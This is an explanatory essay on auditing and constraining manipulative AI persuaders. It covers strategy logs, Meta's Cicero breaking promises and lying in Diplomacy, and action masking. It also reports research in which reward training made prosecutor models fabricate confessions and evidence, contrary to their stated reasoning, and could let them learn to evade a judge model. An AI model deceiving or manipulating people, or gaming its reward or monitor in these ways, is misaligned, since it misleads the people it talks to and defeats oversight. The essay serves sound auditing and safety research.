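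These rates may not apply to ordinary strategies. Language models are trained not to threaten or shame people, and Huang and colleagues had to present the tactics as educational or experimental to get around that training. The training does not discourage a strategy like "ask a question", so adherence may well be higher there, but the paper gives no figure. The standard measures of success rate, average turns and price do not test adherence.

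Even in the printed negotiation, one label may not match its sentence. The label "counter-noprice" seems to mean a counter-offer that names no price, but the sentence under it includes the phrase "already stretching at $420". That phrase is also a claim about the buyer's limit, which no label records.

Adherence is the share of turns labelled as threats that contain a threat. An auditor also needs to know how many threats appear under other labels. Suppose a log has 1,000 turns, 50 of them labelled as threats. At 86 per cent adherence, 43 of the 50 contain a threat. If 5 per cent of the other 950 turns also contain one, that adds about 48 more, so over half of the threats have other labels despite the high adherence. Huang and colleagues don't report how often threats appear under other labels.

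Some designs make extra content more likely. For example, GDP-Zero's response selection picks among sentences with the same label based on how well each worked on a simulated donor.

### Can harmless labels form a manipulative sequence?

Some persuasion techniques take more than one turn. In "door in the face", for example, the system makes a large request and then a smaller one. If the planner's only label for both is "request a donation", the log contains two identical entries, and an auditor can't tell the technique from simple persistence. If the log also stored the amounts, as the 2018 negotiation bots did with labels such as `propose(150)`, the auditor would see a request for $50 followed by one for $5.

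An auditor sometimes needs more than the recorded amounts. To detect that the Facebook bot was feigning interest in the books, for example, the auditor would also need to know the bot's private values for the items.

The label "question" is similarly ambiguous, because a planner may choose it to find out what a person needs or where they are weak. An auditor who suspected the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found could compare what the system did after asking different people similar questions, but would have to read people's answers as well as the labels.

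A log preserves the order of strategies, so an auditor can search it for known patterns. The auditor cannot approve every sequence in advance, because even the eleven bargaining strategies of Deng and colleagues form 1,331 sequences of three turns and more than 200 million of eight.

A speaker can also spread a deception over conversations with different people, making a promise to one person and telling another about a plan to break it. Neither conversation looks suspicious on its own. This happens often in the board game Diplomacy, for which Meta built an agent whose messages depended on a recorded plan.

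### Cicero's messages and planned moves

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and then they all submit their orders at the same time. Players need allies to make progress, but no agreement is binding.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, 2022) introduced Meta's agent, Cicero. Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people. The researchers did not tell them they were facing a program. Cicero's average score was 25.8 per cent, against 12.4 per cent for its opponents.

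Cicero's planner produces an *intent*, which is the set of moves Cicero plans to make and the moves it aims to get the recipient to make. Its generator, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, turns the intent, the state of the game and the conversation into a message. The intent serves as the strategy label, but it describes actions on the board instead of ways of arguing, so an auditor can compare it with the moves Cicero then made.

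The language model learned from 12.9 million messages in human games. The records include each player's messages and final orders, but not what the player was planning while writing. If the researchers had used the final orders as the plan, examples of players lying would have trained the model to promise support when the plan was to attack.

The researchers instead trained another model to predict orders from conversations, leaving out the turns that looked least truthful. According to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, these were the 5 per cent most likely to provoke a message such as "you lied to me last turn". The model estimated, for every message, which moves an honest sender would have been planning. Cicero's language model thus learned to write what an honest player with a given plan would write.

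Experts checked messages for 126 situations and found 92.86 per cent consistent with Cicero's plan. That is higher than the adherence Huang and colleagues measured, but a version of Cicero given the game state but not the plan still reached 83.33 per cent. Many messages are compatible with almost any plan, so an adherence rate means little without such a baseline.

A filter then removed messages that seemed to contradict the plan. In a test, it caught 65 per cent of the contradictory messages.

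### Telling a lie from a change of plan

Cicero's planner runs again every time Cicero sends or receives a message, and its last plan becomes the orders for the turn. It chooses the action a with the highest value of

u(a) + λ · log τ(a)

Here u(a) is the expected result of the action, and τ(a) is the probability that a human player would take it after the same conversation. The second term favours actions that fit what Cicero has said, but its weight λ is only 0.003.

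Suppose Cicero has promised peace, so that τ is 0.90 for staying put and 0.01 for attacking. The promise gives staying put an advantage of 0.003 × log(0.90 / 0.01), or about 0.0135. If u is measured as a share of the final score, Cicero will attack whenever doing so raises its expected share by more than about 1.4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues chose this small weight so that Cicero could deviate when the expected human move was poor.

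A promise can therefore match Cicero's plan when Cicero sends it and be broken minutes later. Cicero also drops messages that would reduce the expected value of its planned moves, so it is unlikely to warn the ally. With a log of the plan behind each message, an auditor could sort promises as follows:

| Promise matches the plan at the time | Orders match the promise | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
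| Yes | Yes | Cicero kept its word |
| Yes | No | Cicero changed its plan later |
| No | No | The promise was false when sent, through planning or a writing error |
| No | Yes | The promise was false when sent, but a later plan made it true |

A transcript and the final orders would not separate the second row from the third.

The plan can also expose an omission. Bakhtin and colleagues replayed one position with Cicero as England and gave it three different plans. Under one plan, which included an aggressive move into the Barents Sea against Russia, Cicero mentioned the move to Germany but asked Russia only whether it would mind an English army in Norway. Cicero sent Russia the same message under another plan without that move, so an auditor needs the log to tell in which case Cicero was hiding an attack.

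### Meta's honesty claims and the evidence against them

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that controlling Cicero's messages through its plans made it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". One of Cicero's developers said it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. In a 2024 paper in *Patterns*, Park and colleagues examined transcripts of the games and concluded that both claims were false.

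In Park and colleagues' main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then told England it would help defend England if anyone invaded that sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they could attack. Park and colleagues argue that this was premeditated, because Cicero planned the betrayal with Germany before making the promise to England.

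The order of the messages supports the accusation that Cicero deceived England. The log could show whether the plan already contained a hostile move when Cicero wrote to England, but the absence of one would not rule out deception. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of moves for the current turn. A promise about what it would do if somebody invaded need not conflict with any of those moves, so the message could pass a consistency check and still deceive England.

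In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. An auditor can check this excuse because the planner assigns probabilities to the other players' moves. If the planner had given a Russian attack a low probability, the excuse was false. Bakhtin and colleagues concede that intents give little control over how Cicero explains its actions, so the language model may have written what a human player would say.

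The plan has no bearing on the third example, because no move on the board could confirm or contradict what Cicero said. After a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, which doesn't require an intention to deceive. Meta's stronger claim is about intention, so a promise that Cicero made honestly and later broke is compatible with it, although the betrayed player loses just as much. The North Sea case is harder to reconcile with the claim, unless the logs show that Cicero wasn't planning the attack when it reassured England.

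These examples do not show how often Cicero deceived people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 games in which the human players knew that some opponents were programs. Software extracted the moves each message promised and compared them with the sender's final orders. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76 per cent of its messages to humans. Humans did so in 1.2 per cent of their messages to Cicero and 1.5 per cent of their messages to each other.

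These rates are rough, because about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were false alarms, and it missed nearly three in ten of the real ones. It also missed vaguer deceptions, such as a false offer of alliance. Wongkamjan and colleagues count an unannounced change of plan as deception because it leaves the other player with a false belief. Their test compares only words and orders, so it does not distinguish a change of plan from a promise that was false from the start.

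One study used Cicero's logged plans to measure persuasion. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient followed it and had not been planning that move before the conversation. Humans persuaded other humans in 21.1 per cent of attempts, and Cicero persuaded humans in 10.9 per cent.

Players were poor at detecting deception. They took 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages for lies, twice the rate for messages from humans, although the software found fewer broken commitments by Cicero. Humans marked 45 of their messages to other humans as deliberate lies, and the recipients spotted five. An auditor who relied on user complaints would miss most deception of this kind.

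### Labelling the text afterwards

An auditor can count tactics without a planner by having a person or a language model label each turn of the finished conversation. This works on any system, including one that chooses a strategy and writes the text in a single step.

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, labelled the persuasion techniques that five language models used in simulated conversations about everyday questions, such as advice on marketing or mental health. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, to identify up to three techniques per turn from a list of 40. It found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 turns. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9 per cent of turns and framing in 34.3 per cent.

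The near-total count reflects how broad the list is more than how the models behave. If a sympathetic reply to someone with depression counts as persuasion because it contains encouragement, an auditor cannot treat the presence of a technique as a warning sign. Changes in how often the models use each technique are more informative. When the researchers instructed the models to be persuasive, logical appeals rose to 77.4 per cent of turns, and prompts for the user to reflect fell by 17.6 percentage points to 3.7 per cent. An auditor could look for such a shift after a company updates its chatbot.

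Gemini's labels were often wrong. Two experts labelled 53 replies, and the researchers counted a technique as present if either expert had marked it. Even so, Gemini's precision was only 58.3 per cent, so about four in ten of its labels matched neither expert. A planner's log correctly records which strategy the planner chose, although the sentence generated from it may not match it.

Labels added afterwards can also show what training has encouraged. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a small language model to persuade simulated people, with no planner and no strategy list. After each turn, their program asked the simulated listener three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was more open to the proposal than before. For each question, it took the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", and averaged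 the three to get a belief score B between −1 and 1. The reward for the turn was half the change in that score:

rₜ = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

If a message moved the listener from −0.6 to 0.2, the turn earned 0.4. The final outcome earned a separate reward.

The researchers labelled 5,108 of the persuader's messages with thirteen kinds of move and measured how each move was associated with the per-turn reward and with the outcome. Spelling out who would do what, and by when, was associated with a 16.4-point higher chance of full acceptance but ranked last for its association with the reward. Open questions about the listener's concerns ranked first for association with the reward but had no significant link with acceptance. Across all thirteen moves, the ranking by association with the reward was unrelated to the ranking by association with the outcome.

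An auditor would want this kind of finding because it shows which behaviour a reward favours before anyone relies on the system. The labels for each turn also showed that the trained model asked such questions in about 80 per cent of its opening messages, then moved on to detailed plans and requests for a commitment. This pattern became visible without anyone having to name a strategy during the conversation. But the results are correlations from conversations with simulated people, and Liu and colleagues did not test the system on real people.

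Labelling afterwards therefore weakens the case that a planner makes a system easier to audit. With these labels, an auditor can count tactics, follow them through training, and find a threat that the planner's log records as "inform". But the auditor can't establish what the system was trying to do, and has no recorded choice to change in a replay. Using both methods would be better than using either alone, since an auditor could read the turns where the two labels disagree. Neither method would show whether the $430 claim is true. Liu and colleagues define "evidence" as concrete figures, results or documented precedent in support of the persuader's position, and an invented sale price fits that definition as well as a real one.

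### Effects and the European ban on manipulation

Some legal rules depend on what happened to the person as well as what the system said. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones only if the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

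A strategy log is relevant to the technique, and a log full of "deception" or "coercion" would be strong evidence of the objective. The reward used in training is further evidence of it. Because the article's wording is "objective or effect", a regulator would not have to prove both.

The log contains much less about the person's decision. To show that the person would otherwise have decided differently, a regulator would need a comparison, such as the control group Hackenburg and colleagues used to measure how many extra people signed a petition. Replaying a conversation with a simulated user shows only how the simulator's decision changes. Harm may also appear long after the conversation, for instance when the buyer of a financial product loses money.

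Selling for $80 below the seller's preferred minimum would probably not count as significant harm, even if an auditor proved that the furniture buyer's program had invented the $430 sales and that the lie had changed the seller's mind. The same lie might cause significant harm in a negotiation over somebody's home, and the strategy log would again record it as "inform".

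## Restricting manipulative tactics with rules and penalties

A developer who wants a charity chatbot never to shame people can start by taking "shaming" off the strategy list. If the planner has already learned to use the strategy, the program can block it at the moment of choice, without any retraining. Engineers call this *masking*. *Hybrid Code Networks* (2017) describes it for a dialogue system that combines a neural network with hand-written code. At each turn, the code can supply a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every permitted action. The program multiplies the network's probabilities by this row and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

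π′(a | s) = m(a) · π(a | s) / Σ m(b) · π(b | s)

Here π(a | s) is the planner's probability for strategy a in conversation s, m(a) is 1 for a permitted strategy and 0 for a forbidden one, and the sum runs over all strategies b.

Suppose the planner gives "emotion appeal" a probability of 0.30, "logical appeal" 0.25, "shaming" 0.30 and "request a donation" 0.15. Forbidding "shaming" sets its probability to 0 and leaves the other three with a total of 0.70. Dividing each by 0.70 raises "emotion appeal" to 0.43, "logical appeal" to 0.36 and "request a donation" to 0.21.

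Because the code supplies a new mask at each turn, the rule can depend on what has been said so far. For example, it could block "request a donation" after a clear refusal or after the third request.

### What a mask teaches the planner

Most programs apply the mask slightly earlier, to the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes the usual method, which replaces a forbidden action's score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, so that the action's probability is practically zero.

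They also worked out how the mask affects training. In the charity example, suppose the planner picks "emotion appeal" and receives a return of 1. Policy gradient then adjusts the four scores in proportion to 0.57, −0.36, 0 and −0.21. The zero is for shaming, so this choice does not directly raise or lower that score. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that, oddly, training punishes a permitted action that turns out badly more than a forbidden one.

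A planner trained with a mask may therefore still give shaming a high score. Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training from programs that gather resources in a simple strategy game. The average score fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and from 40 to 17.4 on the largest. On the largest map, the program tried to command a non-existent unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. Such a command does nothing in the game, but a message that shames a donor could do harm. A developer should therefore keep the mask as long as the planner is in use, and anyone who copies the planner needs to copy the mask too.

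The alternative is to leave the forbidden action available and reduce the reward whenever the program takes it. In the same game, masking reached the full score of 40 on all four maps. Penalties matched that on the smallest map at the best setting, but never scored above 1 on the other three. Penalties were unusually hard to learn from in this game because only about two of the 576 positions on the largest map held a unit the program could command, so random trials almost never found one. A planner with one forbidden strategy out of ten would not have this difficulty.

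### What the mask guarantees

The mask prevents the planner from selecting shaming, no matter what the other person writes or how well shaming worked in training. An auditor can confirm this by reading one line of code.

The guarantee does not extend to the generated sentences, which can differ from their labels, as seen in the measured adherence rates. Suppose the generator shames the donor in 84 per cent of turns labelled "shaming" and, by accident, in 10 per cent of those labelled "emotional appeal". If each label accounts for 30 per cent of turns before the mask, the generator shames the donor in 0.30 × 0.84 + 0.30 × 0.10 of turns, or about 28 per cent. The mask removes the "shaming" label and raises the share of emotional appeals to 43 per cent, so the generator still shames the donor in 0.43 × 0.10 of turns, or about 4 per cent.

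Further training could undo some of that reduction. The mask does not change the reward, so if the emotional appeals that cause guilt raise the most money, the planner will learn to request emotional appeals more often. If it requested only emotional appeals, the share of shaming turns would rise to 10 per cent.

### The same cut in a tree search

A planner that searches ahead needs to apply the mask at every simulated turn as well as at the real one. Otherwise the search could give a friendly question a high value because shaming two simulated turns later led to a donation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, describes how board-game programs can do this by using the game's rules to simulate positions during the search. GDP-Zero can use its list of permitted strategies in the same way.

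In the charity example, the search deletes the branch for shaming and gives the other three strategies priors of 0.43, 0.36 and 0.21. Setting shaming's prior to zero would not be enough on its own. In GDP-Zero's selection rule, a zero prior removes the exploration bonus, but an untried strategy still normally starts with an average value of 0. Suppose the donor is reluctant, the exploration constant c is 1, and each permitted strategy has an average value of −0.30 after ten visits. "Emotion appeal" then scores −0.30 + 0.43 × √30 / 11, or −0.09, and the other two score lower. Shaming scores 0, so the search would try it next.

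Some searches, such as NRPA-GD, draw whole conversations at random. If the program draws a forbidden strategy, it can discard it and draw again. *Optimised Playout Implementations for the Ludii General Game System* (2021) shows, for board games, that this leaves the ratios between the probabilities of legal moves unchanged. For example, if an emotional appeal and a donation request are both allowed and the appeal was twice as likely before the rule was applied, it is still twice as likely afterwards.

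None of this affects GDP-Zero's response selection, which could still favour an emotional appeal that works by causing guilt.

### Setting the price by rule

A developer can narrow the gap between label and sentence by letting rules decide more of the content. The 2018 negotiation bots had a version with hand-written price rules, and later researchers combined such rules with a language model. Xia, He and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, built a buyer called OG-Narrator, in which a formula sets each offer and a language model writes the words around it:

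p = (0.5 + 0.5 · t / tₘ) · B

B is the buyer's budget, t is the number of turns so far and tₘ is the turn limit. With a budget of $120 and a limit of ten turns, the buyer opens at $60 and then offers $66, $72 and so on. It accepts as soon as the seller asks for no more than the current p.

Xia and colleagues first tested language models as buyers without the formula, on 930 products with real Amazon prices. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) played the seller. The prompt included a rule that buyers must never pay more than their budget, but every model's overpayments outweighed its savings. One cause was the buyers' high first offers, which averaged 81 to 100 per cent of the budget and left little room to bargain.

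All seven retested models made a profit with the formula. When the buyer's budget exceeded the seller's cost, so that a deal could suit both sides, Yi-34B closed 34 per cent of deals on its own and 90 per cent with OG-Narrator. Phi-2, a small model with no training in conversation, made the largest profit, and its share of deals closed rose from 14 to 88 per cent. The schedule of offers evidently mattered far more than the quality of the writing.

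The buyers' profits were also large partly because the simulated seller was a weak opponent. Each of the seven buyers took more than 100 per cent of the available profit, which is possible only if the seller lost money overall, and a real shop would refuse to sell at a loss like this.

OG-Narrator sets a firm limit on price but cannot adapt its offers to the seller. It follows the same schedule with a desperate seller and a stubborn one, and a seller who knows the formula can wait while the offers climb towards the full budget. Xia and colleagues accept that letting the model choose its own rate of concession might work better. *FishBargain* (2025) describes an agent that bargains for sellers of second-hand goods and uses a less predictable rule. Its planner picks the move, and the program draws a price at random between a lower and an upper bound, taking account of the buyer's last offer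 and the seller's lowest acceptable price.

A model can also learn a price limit through training. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports that training a 30-billion-parameter seller reduced the share of negotiations in which it sold below cost from 14.8 per cent to zero. The printed margins of error imply about 250 test negotiations, so the true rate could still be around 1 per cent, and it might be higher with buyers unlike those in training. A line of code that rejects any price below cost enforces the limit whoever the buyer is.

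### Rules for numbers and claims in words

A price rule does not restrict what the model writes about the price. In a test by Xia and colleagues without OG-Narrator's price formula, a buyer model had a budget of $319.20 for a smartwatch listed at $399. It wrote that its budget was $31 and offered $29, and the seller accepted despite a cost of $329. The buyer model was confused, but a deliberate lie would have read the same. The formula would have prevented the $29 offer by setting the opening offer at about $160, but the model could still have told the seller that it had only $160 to spend.

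*TERMS-Bench* (2026) tries to restrict the words too. In this negotiation test, a program sets the simulated party's action and price, along with cues for its tone and strategy, before a language model writes the message. The prompt instructs the model to repeat the exact price, keep the action unchanged and add no new information. A program can easily check whether the message contains the price, but checking for new information is harder, and the prompt alone doesn't ensure that the model adds none. If the model obeyed, it could not invent recent sales at $430 the way the furniture buyer may have, but it also could not offer a good argument that the program had not supplied.

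### Taking sentences from a corpus

The most restrictive option is to stop the model writing sentences at all. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, come close to this with a charity persuader that has 27 strategies. A trained planner chooses a strategy, and the program then looks for a suitable sentence among those that people wrote in PersuasionForGood. It ranks each candidate i by

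score(i) = 0.8 · sim(i, c) − 0.2 · max sim(i, j)

where c is the recent conversation, j is any candidate already selected, and sim measures similarity of meaning. A sentence with a similarity of 0.85 to the conversation and 0.90 to an earlier selection scores 0.50. One with similarities of 0.80 and 0.20 scores 0.60 and wins, although it fits the conversation slightly less well.

A reviewer could read every sentence in such a collection before anyone used the system. The 10,600 persuader turns in PersuasionForGood would take one person a few weeks to read. The reviewer would also have to remove claims that are false when a program makes them, such as saying it has donated.

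Zeng and colleagues did not build the system for this kind of review, which would fail because a language model writes the reply whenever the best match scores below 0.8 for similarity. This is likely to happen when the donor brings up something unusual, which is also when a reviewer would most want to know what the system will write. Without this fallback, the system would have to answer such a donor with a sentence meant for someone else. Even with it, Zeng and colleagues expect the retrieved sentences to be of limited use outside this one charity task.

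The system also has rules about sequences, which can limit patterns that build up over several turns. A conversation may contain at most three donation requests, and some appeals exclude each other. But Zeng and colleagues describe these rules only for generating 1,000 practice dialogues. In testing, the planner picks the strategy with the highest estimated value. Practice dialogues with at most three requests may make a fourth less likely but cannot rule it out, whereas a mask that counted requests could.

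One part of the reward penalises the planner when a donor agrees to give and then changes their mind, as people may do after being pressured into a promise. This penalty reduced retractions in simulation, but no people tested the system. The system also has to predict these changes of mind from the text, and its predictor explains only about 6 per cent of the variation in them.

### Rewarding one model for changing beliefs

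A mask works only if the system chooses what to do in a separate step, where the program can block the choice. If a single model decides what to do and writes it in one step, a developer can instead forbid tactics in the prompt or discourage them in training. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*.

The task lets a reader check whether a claim is invented. It uses 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each trial comes with a list of evidence. A small language model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, plays the prosecutor and sees the list, while a larger model plays the juror without seeing it. The prosecutor makes three speeches, and after each one the juror gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. A neutral juror starts at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1.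 A specific fact counts as a fabrication if a speech presents it as part of the record but it appears in neither the evidence nor the case description.

In the first experiment, the reward was the rise in the juror's belief plus a small bonus for correct formatting. After 100 training steps, the average rise with a stubborn juror had gone from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger, out of a maximum of 0.90. Over the same period, fabricated claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. Nearly every trial with a stubborn juror contained at least one, as did 73 per cent of trials with a neutral juror.

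One trial concerned two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first speech, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and mentioned the lack of a confession or an eyewitness. The trained model noted these gaps in its written reasoning, and its next speech cited a handwritten confession ("I took the clothes. Put them under the bed.") and a surveillance video from the pub. The evidence contained neither, and the court's records end in 1913, before surveillance video existed.

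The same models also fabricated more on two tasks they had not been trained on, in which they played a seller inviting a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advising a patient. The number of fabricated claims more than doubled for the larger model.

The juror's instructions made lying unusually effective. The juror was told that the prosecutor might leave evidence out, but that any evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true". In a real trial, a defence lawyer would ask to see the video. But a donor or a furniture seller often can't check a claim, so the experiment is more realistic for them than for a courtroom.

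Honest methods were also associated with success. Wei and colleagues labelled 8,800 sets of speeches with 42 strategies and compared each strategy's presence with the juror's final belief, adjusting for the strength of the case and the version of the prompt and model. Misrepresenting the evidence, telling the juror what to believe and fabricating had some of the strongest positive associations, but the association for logical appeals was also positive. The reward does not distinguish between these methods, so training can reinforce whichever one the model finds first.

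### Forbidding tactics in the prompt

Wei and colleagues classed 31 of the 42 strategies as legitimate and forbade the other 11. Four of the forbidden strategies are *distortive*, including false information and misrepresentation. Seven are *coercive*, including threats, social punishment and "belief coercion", which means dictating what the listener should conclude. The legitimate strategies include time pressure, scarcity and appeals to guilt or fear, so a system could obey every rule in this experiment and still use tactics that El-Sayed and colleagues regard as manipulative.

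One version of the prompt defined all 42 strategies and included an instruction never to use the forbidden ones. Before any reward training, this reduced the number of forbidden tactics per trial by 6.2 per cent for the smaller model and 13.8 per cent for the larger. The benefit faded during training for belief change, and the models soon returned to the forbidden tactics.

They did so even when their written reasoning repeated the ban. In one assault case from 1849, the smaller model listed the legitimate strategies it would use, including "evidence-based persuasion", and wrote that there would be "No false claims or misrepresentation". It then gave a letter a date and a history of verification that were not in the evidence. The speech would have looked blameless in a log that recorded only the strategies the model named.

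Fine-tuning some models on 614 sets of speeches without forbidden tactics worked better at first than the ban alone. The speeches were written either by the original model or by GPT-5.4 mini. This effect also faded under reward training, although the models trained on GPT-5.4 mini's speeches continued to use fewer forbidden tactics than the others.

To compare strategies, Wei and colleagues also wrote a prompt that, like a planner's instruction, gave the model exactly one of the 42 strategies and strictly forbade the rest. The paper does not report how often the models kept to that strategy, a figure that would be useful to anyone building a planner. Its analysis relies on the strategies that a judge model found in the speeches, which may differ from the assigned ones.

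A model might also break the rule because it doesn't recognise that it has made a claim up. Wei and colleagues tested this by giving models fabricated claims and asking whether each was a true fact about the case. Models with more reward training made more mistakes, and all models did worse when asked in the middle of the trial. Extra training made the models almost perfect at recognising fabrications, but it hardly changed how many forbidden tactics they used. Recognising false claims was evidently not enough to stop the models from making them while the reward still favoured them.

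### A charge for each tactic

The researchers then changed the reward. A judge model read each set of speeches and decided whether each of the 11 forbidden tactics was present. Every tactic found cost 0.3:

r = (final belief − initial belief) + 0.1 · f − 0.3 · (number of forbidden tactics used)

Here f is the formatting score, which the following sums leave out. Suppose a prosecutor raises a juror's belief from 0.10 to 0.80 by inventing a confession and dictating the verdict. The reward is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. An honest prosecutor who raises it only to 0.50 gets a higher reward, 0.40. If the first prosecutor had reached 0.80 by inventing the confession without dictating the verdict, the reward would have been 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, the same as the honest prosecutor's. A forbidden tactic therefore increases the reward only if it adds more than 0.30 to the juror's belief.

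The penalty applies once per tactic per trial, so a model that has already fabricated a confession receives no further penalty for fabricating a video in the same trial.

The table shows the results with a stubborn juror. All versions include the ban in the prompt. The paper does not state the baseline for the last two rows, but it was probably the model before reward training.

| Version | Forbidden tactics, 4B | Forbidden tactics, 8B | Rise in belief, 4B | Rise in belief, 8B |
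|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban only, before reward training | −6.2% | −13.8% | | |
| Ban and own examples, before reward training | −19.2% | −27.2% | | |
| Ban and GPT-5.4 mini's examples, before reward training | −45.1% | −16.4% | | |
| Ban and penalty, after 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| Ban, GPT-5.4 mini's examples and penalty, after 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

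The penalty's effect lasted through training, unlike the ban's, but it also limited how persuasive the models became. Training without a penalty had increased the average rise in belief by about 75 per cent for the smaller model and more than doubled it for the larger. With both the ban and the penalty, the gains were 27 and 26 per cent. Starting from good examples recovered some of the lost persuasiveness, especially for the larger model. The best versions balanced persuasiveness against forbidden tactics about as well as GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, which are much stronger models.

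Coercive tactics accounted for most of the reduction, while distortion was harder to remove, perhaps partly because of the size of the penalty. A forged confession can easily add more than 0.30 to a juror's belief, which may outweigh the penalty, whereas "I urge you to update your belief" probably adds much less. Wei and colleagues did not test other penalties, so it is unclear whether a higher one would have removed the fabrications or only made the models overly cautious.

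In the case of the sailor's clothes, the smaller model, trained with GPT-5.4 mini's examples and the penalty, argued from the locked room, the clothes under the bed and the defendants' denials. It did not invent a confession, and the juror's belief rose to 0.35 after the first speech and 0.82 after the second. But both speeches left out a witness's testimony that she had carried the bag into the front room and put it on her own bed. Omitting evidence is not among the 11 forbidden tactics, so the model received no penalty for it.

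### Whether the judge can be trusted

These reductions depend on the judge model's verdicts. Wei and colleagues had doctoral students in computer science review the verdicts on 30 sets of speeches, with 11 verdicts per set. The students agreed with 95 per cent of the 330 verdicts (kappa 0.81) and disagreed with about 16. For the six most common tactics, agreement was 91 per cent (kappa 0.78).

The students saw the judge's answers before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement. The sample contained no speeches from the models that fabricated the most, those trained on belief change alone. Its speeches from penalised models came from halfway through their training.

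The same judge both imposed the penalty and counted the tactics afterwards. A model that learned to fabricate in ways this judge missed would therefore avoid the penalty and lower the published count. The judge's instructions make this possible because they define a false claim as a specific new fact, such as a named person, an object, a document, a date or a number, and put anything doubtful in a separate category that carries no penalty. "A handwritten note reads 'I took the clothes'" would count as a false claim, but "everything in that house pointed to a guilty secret" might not. A second judge not used in training, or a human count of fabrications at the end, would show how much of the reduction was real.

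### Would a planner have prevented the fabrications?

No published experiment appears to have trained both a split system and a single model with the same language model, listener and reward. Wei and colleagues show what can happen to a single model, but they do not show that a split system would have behaved better.

A split system should still limit how far fabrication can rise, because its frozen generator keeps the same tendencies throughout training. Suppose the generator fabricates in 5 per cent of logical appeals and 30 per cent of credibility appeals. A planner that uses credibility appeals a fifth of the time, and logical appeals otherwise, will produce fabrications in 10 per cent of turns. If training raises the share of credibility appeals to nine-tenths, the rate rises to 27.5 per cent. That is a serious deterioration, but the rate cannot exceed 30 per cent in similar conversations,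 because that is the generator's rate under its worst permitted label. Reward training on the wording itself has no such ceiling, and in the Old Bailey experiment fabrication became nearly universal.

The ceiling holds only if nothing else selects sentences for their effect. GDP-Zero could exceed it by selecting responses, without changing any weights, and CSTPO could exceed it by training the wording.

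A developer could also combine the two approaches by masking strategies that are unacceptable however they are worded and penalizing the planner for what the generator writes under the others. With a penalty of 0.3 for every turn that contains a fabrication, the average penalty in this example would be 0.09 for a credibility appeal and 0.015 for a logical appeal. The planner would then choose the credibility appeal only when its estimated reward before the penalty was at least 0.075 higher. The generator would still fabricate in 30 per cent of credibility appeals, but the penalty would discourage the planner from requesting them.
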